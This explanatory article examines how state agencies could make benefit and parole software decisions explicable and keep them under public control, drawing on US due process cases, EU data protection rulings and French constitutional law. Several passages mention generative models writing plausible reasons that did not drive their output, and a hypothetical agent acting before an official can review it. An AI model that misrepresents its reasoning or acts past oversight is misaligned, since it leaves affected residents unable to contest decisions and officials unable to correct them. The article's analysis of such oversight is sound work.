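# Requiring a state government's AI to give explicable decisions and stay under human control

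## What would the requirement ask of a government agency?

Public agencies use software to help decide who receives unemployment pay, food aid or an early discharge from parole. These are administrative decisions, in which a public body settles a particular person's rights or duties. Some laws and court rulings require the agency to be able to explain each decision, and require officials who answer to the public to keep control of how the software behaves. In the United States, much of the pressure to explain comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has written both requirements into a statute that sorts government AI into three levels of automation. Here, "state government" means the government of a state or province within a federation, such as New York or Schleswig-Holstein.

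AI software is already common in government agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available to them.

A hypothetical state agency sets how many hours of home care an elderly or disabled resident receives each week. An assessor fills in a form, a model turns the answers into a number of hours, and an official signs the decision. A vendor (the company that builds, hosts or updates the software an agency uses) trained the model on the agency's past awards and runs it on its own servers. The agency makes 40,000 of these decisions a year. In one of them, it cuts a resident's care from last year's 30 hours a week to 20 and notifies her by letter.

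### Explicable decisions and state control

Her decision is explicable if the agency can state its grounds truthfully and in enough detail for her to understand and contest them. A letter that mentions only a score below some threshold may be true, but she cannot argue with it. If the letter cites her improved mobility, she has something to dispute, but the letter misleads her if mobility had no effect on the score. The agency's statement of reasons, meaning the facts and legal rules it gives as its grounds, therefore has to pass a test of explanation fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what drove the software's output. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) similarly treats explanations in public benefits as legal instruments and argues that someone must be able to verify them as well as follow them.

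Many agencies would first have to start recording how their systems produce decisions. In *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal for the Australian public sector, Andrews (2022) observes that many government systems produce outputs without recording the rules and data behind them. When someone challenges an output, staff have to work through the case by hand. They may find a good reason for the result, but they can't know whether the system reached it that way.

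State control means that officials answerable to the public have the power to decide how the software behaves, rather than a vendor, another government or the software itself. It differs from controllability, the technical property that lets people direct, correct, limit and stop a system. A model with an off switch is controllable, but the state does not control it if only the vendor can use the switch. State control is also broader than human review, in which an official examines the output in a single case and has the power to change it.

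Two tools in California's prisons show that an agency can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes a risk score called CSRA, which uses a person's age, gender and criminal record to predict a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. People with the top score of 5 cannot enter the state's community reentry programs. State regulations require the tool, and a state university revalidated the scoring program, so the state has firm control over the formula. Yet the corrections department "cannot change automated CSRA scores", and anyone who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. The same department uses COMPAS to plan rehabilitation, and counselors can override its result when it does not fit the person. But the department pairs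 COMPAS with CSRA to avoid relying on a single "black box" algorithm.

### Source code, accuracy, fairness and security

Publishing source code meets neither demand. A trained model's code describes how to combine the answers on a form with learned weights, which are usually stored in a separate file. Even with both the code and the weights, the home-care resident would need a specialist to find out why she lost ten hours. Publication also does not show that the vendor is running the published version. An agency could give full, truthful reasons while keeping its code secret, though outsiders would find those reasons harder to check.

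Accuracy, fairness and security are also separate from explainability. The US standards institute NIST lists them separately in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, and warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

There is a serious argument that accuracy should matter more than reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law article, concedes that most of its own proposals check whether an agency followed a proper process, not whether the software reaches correct conclusions. It suggests that AI may allow direct oversight of substance, with less procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) disagrees, at least in emphasis, and treats reason-giving and review as first-order requirements alongside accuracy. The case for reasons seems stronger from the resident's point of view. Even if the model is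 right 95% of the time, a resident who is given no reasons can't tell whether her case is in the other 5%.

An agency's measured accuracy also depends on which errors it counts. Under a recent federal law, most states whose error rate in food-aid payments is 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. A finance writer quoted in Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* points out that the main error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. A state could therefore improve its official accuracy while still denying food aid to eligible people.

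An agency has to test for unfairness separately, even if it can explain its decisions. It may explain an unfair rule perfectly well, and a model that makes equally few mistakes for every group may provide no explanation for any of them. Explanations do make unfairness easier to find, which is a good reason to want them.

People probably confuse control with security more than with anything else, because the word "control" turns up in discussions of both. Nevada's employment agency has been preparing a Google-run tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the data will stay in the continental United States and that the state will control the encryption keys. Those terms govern who can read the data, but not who may change the model. Junggab Son, a computer scientist who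 reviewed the contract and security documents, considered the platform secure but worried that the people reviewing its rulings would trust them too much.

### What "demonstrably" adds

An agency can meet both demands and still be unable to prove it. The international standard that NIST quotes defines validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a system meets the requirements for a specific use. Under that definition, the agency must hold evidence that an outsider, such as a court, an auditor or the resident's lawyer, could check without taking the agency's word. A log of the cases in which reviewers changed the result, with their reasons, is some evidence of human control, while a policy that a human reviews every case only shows what the agency intends.

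California's parole agency has the beginnings of such a log. Its software recommends a response to each parole violation, agents who choose a different one must identify the factors that justify it, and a report tracks these departures. The report can prove that agents are able to depart from the recommendation, but if they rarely do, it cannot show whether the recommendations are good or the agents are accepting them passively.

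Michigan is further from proving that it meets the requirement. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes MiCARA, a case-reading tool that helps state health department staff check food-aid cases before the money goes out. Blake reports that it carried out 17,500 reviews in three months. A department spokesperson said that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". That may be true, but officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot judge how hard it is for specialists to carry out that responsibility. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the civil-liberties group has asked for the records. It has reason to want them, because an earlier Michigan system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000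 people of unemployment fraud.

Agencies' own reports are weak evidence of how their AI systems behave, because agencies have a poor record of reporting even which systems they use. In 2025 California's agencies reported no high-risk automated systems, and a year later they reported six in use. One of the six was COMPAS, which the corrections department had used for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The state's technology department attributed the change to closer questioning of agencies, but each agency still decides for itself whether its system counts as high-risk. In New York, 13 agencies reported 19 programs, but the news outlet New York Focus found several high-profile ones missing, according to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026).

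### Four kinds of software

The difficulty of the proof depends heavily on the software. The oldest kind applies rules that people wrote, such as "if the resident cannot climb stairs, add three hours." The same form always gives the same result, and a programmer can point to the rule that produced it. Officials control such a system by editing the rules. However, as Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) explain in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, fixed rules ignore the particulars of each case. Andrews adds that the rules in government software are often a mixture of legislation and departmental policy, and the policy sometimes conflicts with the law. A truthful explanation would then expose a ground for the decision that has no legal basis, which is one purpose of explanations, though the agency may not welcome it.

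A trained scoring model, like the one in the home-care example, gets its rule from past cases. The developer collects old forms and the hours that officials awarded, and an algorithm searches for weights that reproduce those awards as closely as possible. A person can read a dozen weights, but if there are thousands of interacting ones, the agency needs another method to estimate which answers mattered, and that estimate can be wrong. Better methods also don't remove a legal difficulty. The weights capture what went along with high or low awards in the past, and no statute recognizes "people with similar forms got 20 hours" as a ground for a decision.

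Control is also harder, because officials can't rewrite one line when the law changes. Someone has to retrain the model, and may not have past cases decided under the new law to train it on. Mitrou and colleagues mention a housing benefits pilot that a public body abandoned because the legislation changed too often for the tool to estimate incomes in advance. A self-learning system, which changes its own decision rules from data, adds another problem if it keeps learning after the agency starts using it. The rule that cut the resident's hours in March may no longer exist when she appeals in May.

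Andrews goes further and objects that machine-learning systems in general give different outputs for the same inputs, which would contradict the rule of law. That seems too broad, because it holds for systems that keep learning or pick their outputs partly at random, but a scoring model with frozen weights gives the same score for the same inputs. Her fallback proposal, that an agency that doesn't use a rule-based system should at least test the outputs against the legal rules, still applies to all machine-learning systems.

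Generative models can seem easier to explain than they are, because they can write fluent reasons for a decision whether or not those reasons shaped it. In tests on old appeals, Nevada's tool sometimes cited an incorrect Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said that staff had fixed both faults. The contract requires that state workers judge the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten, but this standard measures outcomes and doesn't test whether the written reasons are the real ones.

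An agency typically steers a generative model through written instructions, while the vendor keeps control of the model itself. California's cannabis regulator, for example, is developing a tool to spot packaging that appeals to children. The regulator wrote the instructions, which refer directly to its regulations, and an OpenAI model assesses the image. The regulator can rewrite the instructions at any time, and it plans quarterly reviews for "model drift", meaning changes in how the model behaves.

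AI agents are systems that carry out tasks through other software. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes them as a shift from systems that produce outputs to systems that act. A home-care agent might fetch a client's hospital records, recalculate their hours of care, cancel a carer's Thursday visit and send the client a letter. A truthful explanation would have to cover every step, including which records the agent looked at and which it skipped. An official who reviews the case only after the last step does so when the agent has already cancelled the visit.

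Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that by the time a person sees the output, the system's design has already fixed the important choices, such as which goals to pursue and how to weigh them. Santoro therefore wants limits in place beforehand, including thresholds that trigger human review and automatic pauses, and wants vendors to demonstrate them before winning a contract. The main example is an invented city platform, and Santoro accepts that public administration has not yet fully adopted such systems, so the argument is largely a forecast. Still, adopting the limits early would take little effort.

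### How much the software decides

The automation level is how much of a decision the software makes, which is separate from how the software works. Engineers have graded automation levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. For government, Mitrou and colleagues use three arrangements: the software decides alone, a human takes part in the process, or the software only recommends and the official may decide otherwise. For agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades the user's role in five steps, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

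States are already spreading work across these levels. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the Kansas labor department's new system handles some adjudication automatically and leaves workers the cases that need human judgment. Mitrou and colleagues call for more human control where relevant facts are unstructured, unknown in advance or missing from the historical data, where it is unclear which law applies, or where the decision balances competing rights and interests. They also cite German administrative procedure law, which allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the official would have had no discretion. On this view, full automation is a poor fit for decisions about home-care hours, because a fact such as a daughter having just moved away may matter a great deal but not appear on the form.

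The software may have more autonomy in practice than on paper. At the approver level, one step below observer, the agent consults a person only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals" at this level. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), and workload surely makes this worse. The home-care agency's 40,000 decisions a year come to 160 signatures a day over 250 working days. Nevada's agency expects human review of an AI-drafted ruling to take between 10 and 30 minutes. At that pace, the home-care agency would need about three to ten full-time reviewers. If it has only one, the signature is a formality and the software in effect decides alone.

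### What the home-care agency would have to show

For the agency to claim that its decisions are demonstrably explicable and under state control, it would need evidence for four statements:

1. The reasons given are the real ones. If the letter tells the resident that she lost ten hours because she can now bathe alone, that answer on the form must have lowered the number. The agency therefore has to keep the form, the model version, the output and the letter for every decision, or there is nothing to test the explanation against.

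2. An official can change the result. The official needs permission in the software to enter a different number, as well as the time and information to notice when 20 hours is wrong. California's corrections department could not make this showing for its automated CSRA scores.

3. Officials can stop the system. They must be able to do so without asking the vendor, and they need some other way to set hours the next morning, because another 160 residents will be waiting. An agency that cannot work without the model has an off switch that it will never use.

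4. Nobody can alter the system without the agency's approval. This covers an update by the vendor, a retraining on new data and a small change to a threshold that someone regards as routine maintenance. The agency has to know which version it approved and be able to establish that the same version is running today. For a model on the vendor's own servers, that takes either access to those servers or proof from the vendor that an outsider can check.

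## Why must a government be able to explain its decisions?

Courts and legislatures required public bodies to give reasons long before agencies used software. Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 requires a written decision to include the main facts and legal grounds on which the authority acted. It exempts decisions issued with automatic equipment, unless the circumstances of the case call for reasons. That exemption suits a routine fee notice, but it would be hard to apply to the home-care resident, who has lost a third of her care.

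The resident needs reasons in order to contest a mistake. A court needs them too, because a judge who sees only "20 hours" has nothing to compare with the statute. Under the Supreme Court's decision in SEC v. Chenery (1943), American courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, so the agency's lawyers can't supply a better reason afterwards. The duty to give reasons can also expose a mistake before anyone sues, because an official who has to write down a legal ground for a cut may notice that there isn't one.

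### Due process in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments. New York City had been stopping payments before holding a full hearing, and the Court held that people who live on welfare cannot wait that long. Before stopping payments, the city had to send recipients a notice detailing its reasons and let them answer in person and question the witnesses against them. The official who decided the case then had to state the reasons for the decision and identify the evidence behind it.

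Six years later, Mathews v. Eldridge, the leading case for less procedure, limited the right to a hearing before benefits are cut off. George Eldridge had lost federal disability benefits, which do not depend on poverty, and the evidence in such cases came mostly from doctors' reports. The Court decided that a hearing after the cut-off was enough. But it relied partly on the fact that the agency already gave people its tentative conclusion, its reasons and access to the file before stopping payments.

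Mathews also set the test that courts still use. A court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away (along with the probable value of an extra safeguard), and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. The test applies only to someone who already has a protected interest. A resident receiving 30 hours of care has one, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant does.

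Courts do not put numbers on these factors, but hypothetical ones can illustrate the home-care case. Suppose that 10,000 of the agency's 40,000 yearly decisions are cuts and that one cut in ten is wrong. Then 1,000 people a year wrongly lose care, and someone who loses ten hours a week loses 520 hours over the year. If an official spent five minutes checking each cut and writing the reasons for it, the work would take about 830 hours a year, which is less than the 1,040 hours of care that two such people would lose.

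The benefit of the explanation is harder to estimate. A letter that names the answers behind the cut would expose an assessor's mistake about bathing, but it would do little about a wrong weight in the model, because a resident cannot tell from her own letter that the model undervalues her diagnosis. It therefore seems best to give her itemized reasons and to test the model regularly for everyone, which is roughly what a federal judge ordered in Idaho.

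### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program sets an annual budget for each adult with a developmental disability who receives care at home. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in K.W. v. Armstrong describes the software that calculated these budgets. An assessor ticked boxes on a form of about six pages, and the software adjusted a fixed starting sum for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

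Anyone could follow that arithmetic, but the state did not want to show it. According to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a new formula around 2011 cut some people's funds by as much as 42%, and when they asked about it, the state called its math a trade secret. In a ruling quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that one of the state's notices disclosed only that "several factors may have affected their individual budget", without identifying which ones had. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports that the state appealed and the Ninth Circuit left the injunction against the cuts in place.

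Winmill rejected a third version of the notice in 2016 because an assessor could tick a box to show that she had "verified" a change without explaining how. He said a notice would pass if, for example, the assessor observed that the participant had improved at expressing himself and getting dressed, changed the scores, and wrote that down. This standard is fairly modest, because the state had to identify the answers that changed and the evidence for each change, but the notice did not have to justify the dollar value of every answer.

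The accuracy of the formula was a separate problem. The state started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Hundreds more had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software ended up using 733 records. (The court put the unused share at 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300. With those included, it is 79%.)

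State officials estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of participants too little. According to the ruling, 62% of the budgets that staff reconsidered went up, in a review that the state later abolished. Presumably people with a grievance were more likely to get that review, so 62% is not the error rate for everyone. Still, staff with the power to change the tool's number often disagreed with it. The state had never checked how many people received too little, and an official testified that, on legal advice, it had stopped testing because of the lawsuit.

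Winmill held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of property, and a better letter would not have fixed this. He found that the appeals process also violated due process. Appeals often depended on a "health and safety" standard that nobody had defined in writing, and managers who refused an increase gave no reasons. Participants who could not manage an appeal alone were not guaranteed help. The state also kept a scoring booklet out of hearings, although a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The booklet's publisher argued that copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. Applying the Mathews factors, Winmill decided that the risk of wrongful cuts outweighed this harm, and he suggested a protective order and disclosure of only the scoring pages.

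He gave the state 90 days to produce plans for fixing these faults, including one to improve the tool and test it regularly. The parties also agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy the state's budget methods, and the court issued its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) after a hearing on that settlement. The wider settlement has taken much longer to carry out. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which gives the plaintiffs' side, Idaho still had no fair replacement when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process.

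Secrecy became an issue again when Idaho considered a different assessment tool, whose publisher bars Medicaid recipients from reading the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that Magistrate Judge Candy Dale called such an unconditional ban "antithetical to principles of due process". Idaho could get the manual released or choose another tool.

### Arkansas and the rulemaking ground

A court ruled against Arkansas's home-care algorithm mainly on a ground other than its lack of explanation, though people often cite the case for that reason. For about 17 years, nurses had used their own judgment to set weekly hours of home care, commonly up to 56, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2017). In 2016 the state began assigning people to tiers with fixed hours, which nurses could not change. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat and dress,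 had been receiving 56 hours, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). He and other recipients sued.

Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* gives the plaintiffs' alleged average loss of hours as 43%. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, estimates in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the program's 8,000 participants faced cuts. State officials replied that many people had gained hours, but recipients objected that the state could produce no data on gains or cuts. De Liban told the news outlet Axios that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

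The most telling error came out only during the lawsuit. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that this lowered the hours of hundreds of people. An ordinary letter of reasons might not have revealed the error, because it could have listed a diabetic resident's answers accurately without showing that the software mishandled one of them.

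Judge Wendell Griffen barred the algorithm in May 2018 on a different legal ground, that the department had not given adequate public notice before adopting it as a rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The department proposed an emergency rule within days. Griffen held it in contempt, but the state's supreme court reversed him because the emergency rule did not violate the express terms of his order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). A permanent rule took effect that October. Griffen found that the department had adopted it properly and lifted his ban, and the Arkansas Supreme Court then dismissed the remaining appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

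A state could therefore satisfy the Ledgerwood ruling by properly announcing a formula that no one can explain. Public rulemaking still helps with explanation, because it lets people question a method before the state uses it to cut anyone's care, but it doesn't give Ledgerwood the reason he lost his hours.

Arkansas faced that complaint again over its next system. Three recipients alleged a due process violation in a suit that reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2022). Midpage's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* summarizes their claims that the notices lacked details and that the state cut their care immediately even though they had appealed in time to keep it. The state conceded that these cuts were mistakes. The appeals court let the case continue, and the state settled for $460,000, including $120,000 for each plaintiff, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas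 DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

### Houston's secret teacher scores

The same constitutional guarantee binds local bodies such as school districts. Houston's district scored teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher adds to students' test results. Education Week (2017) reports that the scores were a significant part of evaluations between 2011 and 2016, and that the district could dismiss teachers over them. The district had announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News.

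SAS treated the algorithm as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which therefore could not verify its own stated ground for dismissing a teacher. According to Midpage, teachers received summary reports and lists of their students, but not the algorithm or the full data. They could check whether the right children were on the list but could not recalculate their scores. Nobody outside SAS could establish an error rate, so the case has no equivalent of Idaho's 10% to 15%.

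In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial. He dismissed their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. Apparently, a government may use a crude measure as long as it lets people check whether they were measured correctly. Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the algorithm stay secret.

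Houston settled the case in October 2017, before a verdict, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they cannot verify. It also paid $237,000 toward the union's legal costs, according to the AFT, the national teachers' union. Smith's reasoning is probably the best available guide to how an American court would treat a model that nobody can explain, although one trial court's opinion does not bind other courts.

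### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS, the Michigan system behind the false accusations of unemployment fraud, made more of the decision itself than the Idaho or Houston software did. According to plaintiffs in a related federal case, Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, the system compared a claimant's records with those of employers, sent a questionnaire when they differed, and made a finding of fraud if the claimant did not answer within ten days. They said the questionnaire did not disclose what had raised the suspicion, so even people who answered had to guess what it was. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the system had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them.

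According to the Federalist Society's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the plaintiffs alleged that the state then intercepted their tax refunds, garnished their wages and forced them to repay benefits without the minimum process that Michigan's constitution guarantees. Their complaint was that they got no notice and no chance to answer, and it did not depend on the system being hard to understand. The rule "no reply within ten days means fraud" is easy to explain, and a truthful statement of it would have shown at once that the agency had no evidence of intent.

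In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could recover money for a constitutional violation. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) describes the 4–3 ruling as the first to allow such damages where state law provides no other remedy. Michigan Public (2022) quotes Justice Megan Cavanagh as writing that "a right must be enforceable" or it is only a hope.

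The state settled the seven-year-old case that October for $20 million. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes an earlier ruling that limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. As a result, many people the system had accused received nothing from the case.

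### Nebraska in 2026

A pending case in Nebraska raises the question of explanation more directly. The state has used an assessment called interRAI for aged and disabled Medicaid participants since 2021, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026), and extended it to people with developmental disabilities in 2025. The annual budget of one of them, Nicholas Bessey, fell 35%, from $194,279.86 to $126,437.19. His lawyers say in Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026) that his condition had not improved.

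Bessey appealed within the department, disputing several answers on his assessment, and lost in January 2026. The order found that he "did not demonstrate that a change to any of the responses" would affect his funding. The National Health Law Program (2026), which is helping to represent him, published the court petition that quotes the order. An error that doesn't affect the result is harmless, but only someone who can run the formula can find out which errors affect it. The department could have changed each disputed answer and recalculated the budget in minutes.

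Nebraska has a real interest to weigh in the Mathews balance. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that the new tool cut funding for nearly 600 people, but that 717 more people have gained access to services since it arrived, as the state worked through a decades-old waiting list. A state with a limited budget may decide to spread it among more people. That justifies some cuts, but it is little reason to leave them unexplained, because recalculating Bessey's budget with different answers would have cost almost nothing.

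By September 2026, cuts had affected almost 900 people, and Ohio and Indiana were also introducing the tool, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). Nebraska has hired a consulting firm to review the assessment (Dunker, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*, 2026).

### What European law adds

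In the European Union, a resident in Bessey's position could ask for that recalculation under data protection law. This is separate from an agency's ordinary duty to state its reasons, which applies even if nobody asks. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes that duty on the Union's own institutions, and the EU Court of Justice treats it as a general principle that national authorities must also respect when they apply EU law. For purely national matters, such as most social care, the duty comes from national statutes like the German one.

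The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to request information from whoever processes their data, including public authorities. When software makes a significant decision about them without human involvement, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

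The Court of Justice largely settled the argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the check had worked, Dun & Bradstreet would not give her an adequate answer. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

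For the home-care resident, such an answer might be that she would have received 27 hours if the form had recorded that she could not bathe alone. She would then know which fact to dispute and how many hours she could gain. The words "actually applied" also make explanation fidelity part of the legal duty, because a plausible account of a different procedure would not satisfy it. However, the answer would not show why needing help with bathing adds seven hours or whether the statute allows that weight. She would need the agency's statement of reasons, and perhaps a court ruling, to learn that.

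Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. This is closer to Winmill's solution in Idaho than to Smith's in Houston. The person gets less than full disclosure, but someone other than the vendor can examine the information.

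The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency can argue that it doesn't apply by pointing to the official who signs. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. That ruling would probably cover a home-care official who approves nearly every number, but it might not cover one who changes a third of them. The EU's AI Act adds its own right to an explanation, and in 2018 France's Constitutional Council tied explanation to officials' mastery of the software.

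### Do human officials explain themselves any better?

Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs care assessments of this kind, finds it strange to demand that they be intelligible. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said in the article carried by the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, and he thinks people will at some point have to trust the experts who built the system. He argued that a complex formula backed by studies may allocate care better than a simple one. He was not defending Arkansas, which had ignored his advice to phase in changes and let staff adjust the results.

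The old system was not very transparent either. Arkansas claimed that its nurses' judgments had been open to favoritism, although recipients noted a lack of evidence. In Idaho, the manager who decided appeals applied her own understanding of "health and safety" and didn't tell people why they had lost. Psychologists have also found that the reasons people sincerely give for their choices can be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the right, though none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. A nurse who awards 20 hours may also be wrong about why she chose that number.

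This is a good objection to demanding a complete account of everything that influenced a decision, but none of the courts in these cases demanded one, from people or from software. Winmill held the Idaho manager to the same duty to give reasons as the agency that ran the budget tool.

But the comparison leaves out what happens after the reasons are given. Suppose a nurse writes that a resident can bathe alone, and the resident proves that she can't. The nurse then has to restore the hours or find another reason she can defend. Her private motives matter less than her commitment to the reason she gave. If a model produced the number and someone attached the bathing explanation afterwards, the resident can disprove the explanation and the model will still return 20 hours. A wrong explanation therefore does more damage to the right to contest a decision when it comes from software than when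 it comes from a nurse.

The scale of errors differs too. A nurse with odd ideas about diabetes affects only her own clients, while the Arkansas vendor's mistake reached hundreds of people through one piece of software. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system in the mid-2000s, according to research by the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron that the same article cites. But software is easier to question. An agency can change one answer on a form and run a fixed model again, while nobody can rerun a nurse's past decision. It seems reasonable to ask for more fidelity from software, since it is easier to check.

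An agency might reply that its official makes the decision and the model only advises, so it needs to give only the official's reasons. That is fair if the official looked at the case, could have chosen another number and would defend 20 hours without the model. If she simply approved the model's number, her reasons came after the decision, and the agency has to explain the model.

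## Where do constitutional courts require that people keep control of government software?

France's Constitutional Council, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the EU Court of Justice and Italy's highest administrative court have each required people to keep some control over government software. The kind of control differs because the French court dealt with fully automated decisions, the German one with police surveillance, the EU one with airline passengers and the Italian one with teachers' postings. American courts have made no comparable ruling, although they limit how far a government may hand its power to private parties.

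### France: mastering the algorithm

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that let agencies base an administrative decision on an algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before it took effect. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), they argued that an agency which decides this way gives up its power to judge individual cases. They also objected to self-learning systems, because if software revises its own rules, the agency cannot know which rules the software applied to a particular person, and nobody can publish them in advance. They concluded that the government would be handing its power to make regulations to the software.

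The Constitutional Council upheld the law. On its reading, the software could assess people only under rules and criteria that the agency had defined beforehand, so the government had abandoned nothing. An agency could rely on an algorithm alone if it met three conditions:

1. The decision must disclose that it rests on an algorithm, and the agency must describe the algorithm's main features to the person on request.

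2. The person must be able to appeal within the agency, which may not rely on the algorithm alone the second time.

3. The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, political opinions or health.

The Council also relied on a duty to ensure "la maîtrise du traitement algorithmique et de ses évolutions", meaning mastery of the algorithm and of the changes in it. An agency needs this mastery so that it can explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council therefore held that an agency may not base a decision solely on software that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. Being able to switch the software off is not enough for mastery, because the agency must also be able to explain what the software did.

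French law lets agencies keep an algorithm's workings secret for reasons including defense, public safety and the prevention of offenses. Under the disclosure condition, the Council held that an agency which uses this exception may not decide by that algorithm alone. A fraud detector kept secret from fraudsters could still flag a claim, but a person would have to decide the claim. This resembles Judge Smith's reasoning in Houston, where the vendor could keep its secret but the district could lose the right to act on the scores.

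The home-care agency's form is full of health data, so under the ruling a French agency could not let the model set hours alone, however well it understood the model. Oddly, if an official signs each decision, the ban on self-revising software no longer applies, because it covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm. The Council did not say how much the official must do for the decision to count as hers. It also did not set a test for mastery, so an agency could probably claim mastery based on a vendor's manual until a judge asked it to explain an actual case.

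### University places after the algorithm

The French government had already tried full automation and abandoned it. From 2011 a national system called APB assigned applicants to oversubscribed, non-selective university courses, ranking them by education district, order of preference and family situation, and drawing lots to break ties. In 2017 the data protection authority found that automating the whole procedure broke the law. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes the replacement, Parcoursup, in which a committee at each university examines the applications. In 2019, committees for half of all courses first sorted the applications with a spreadsheet tool from the ministry.

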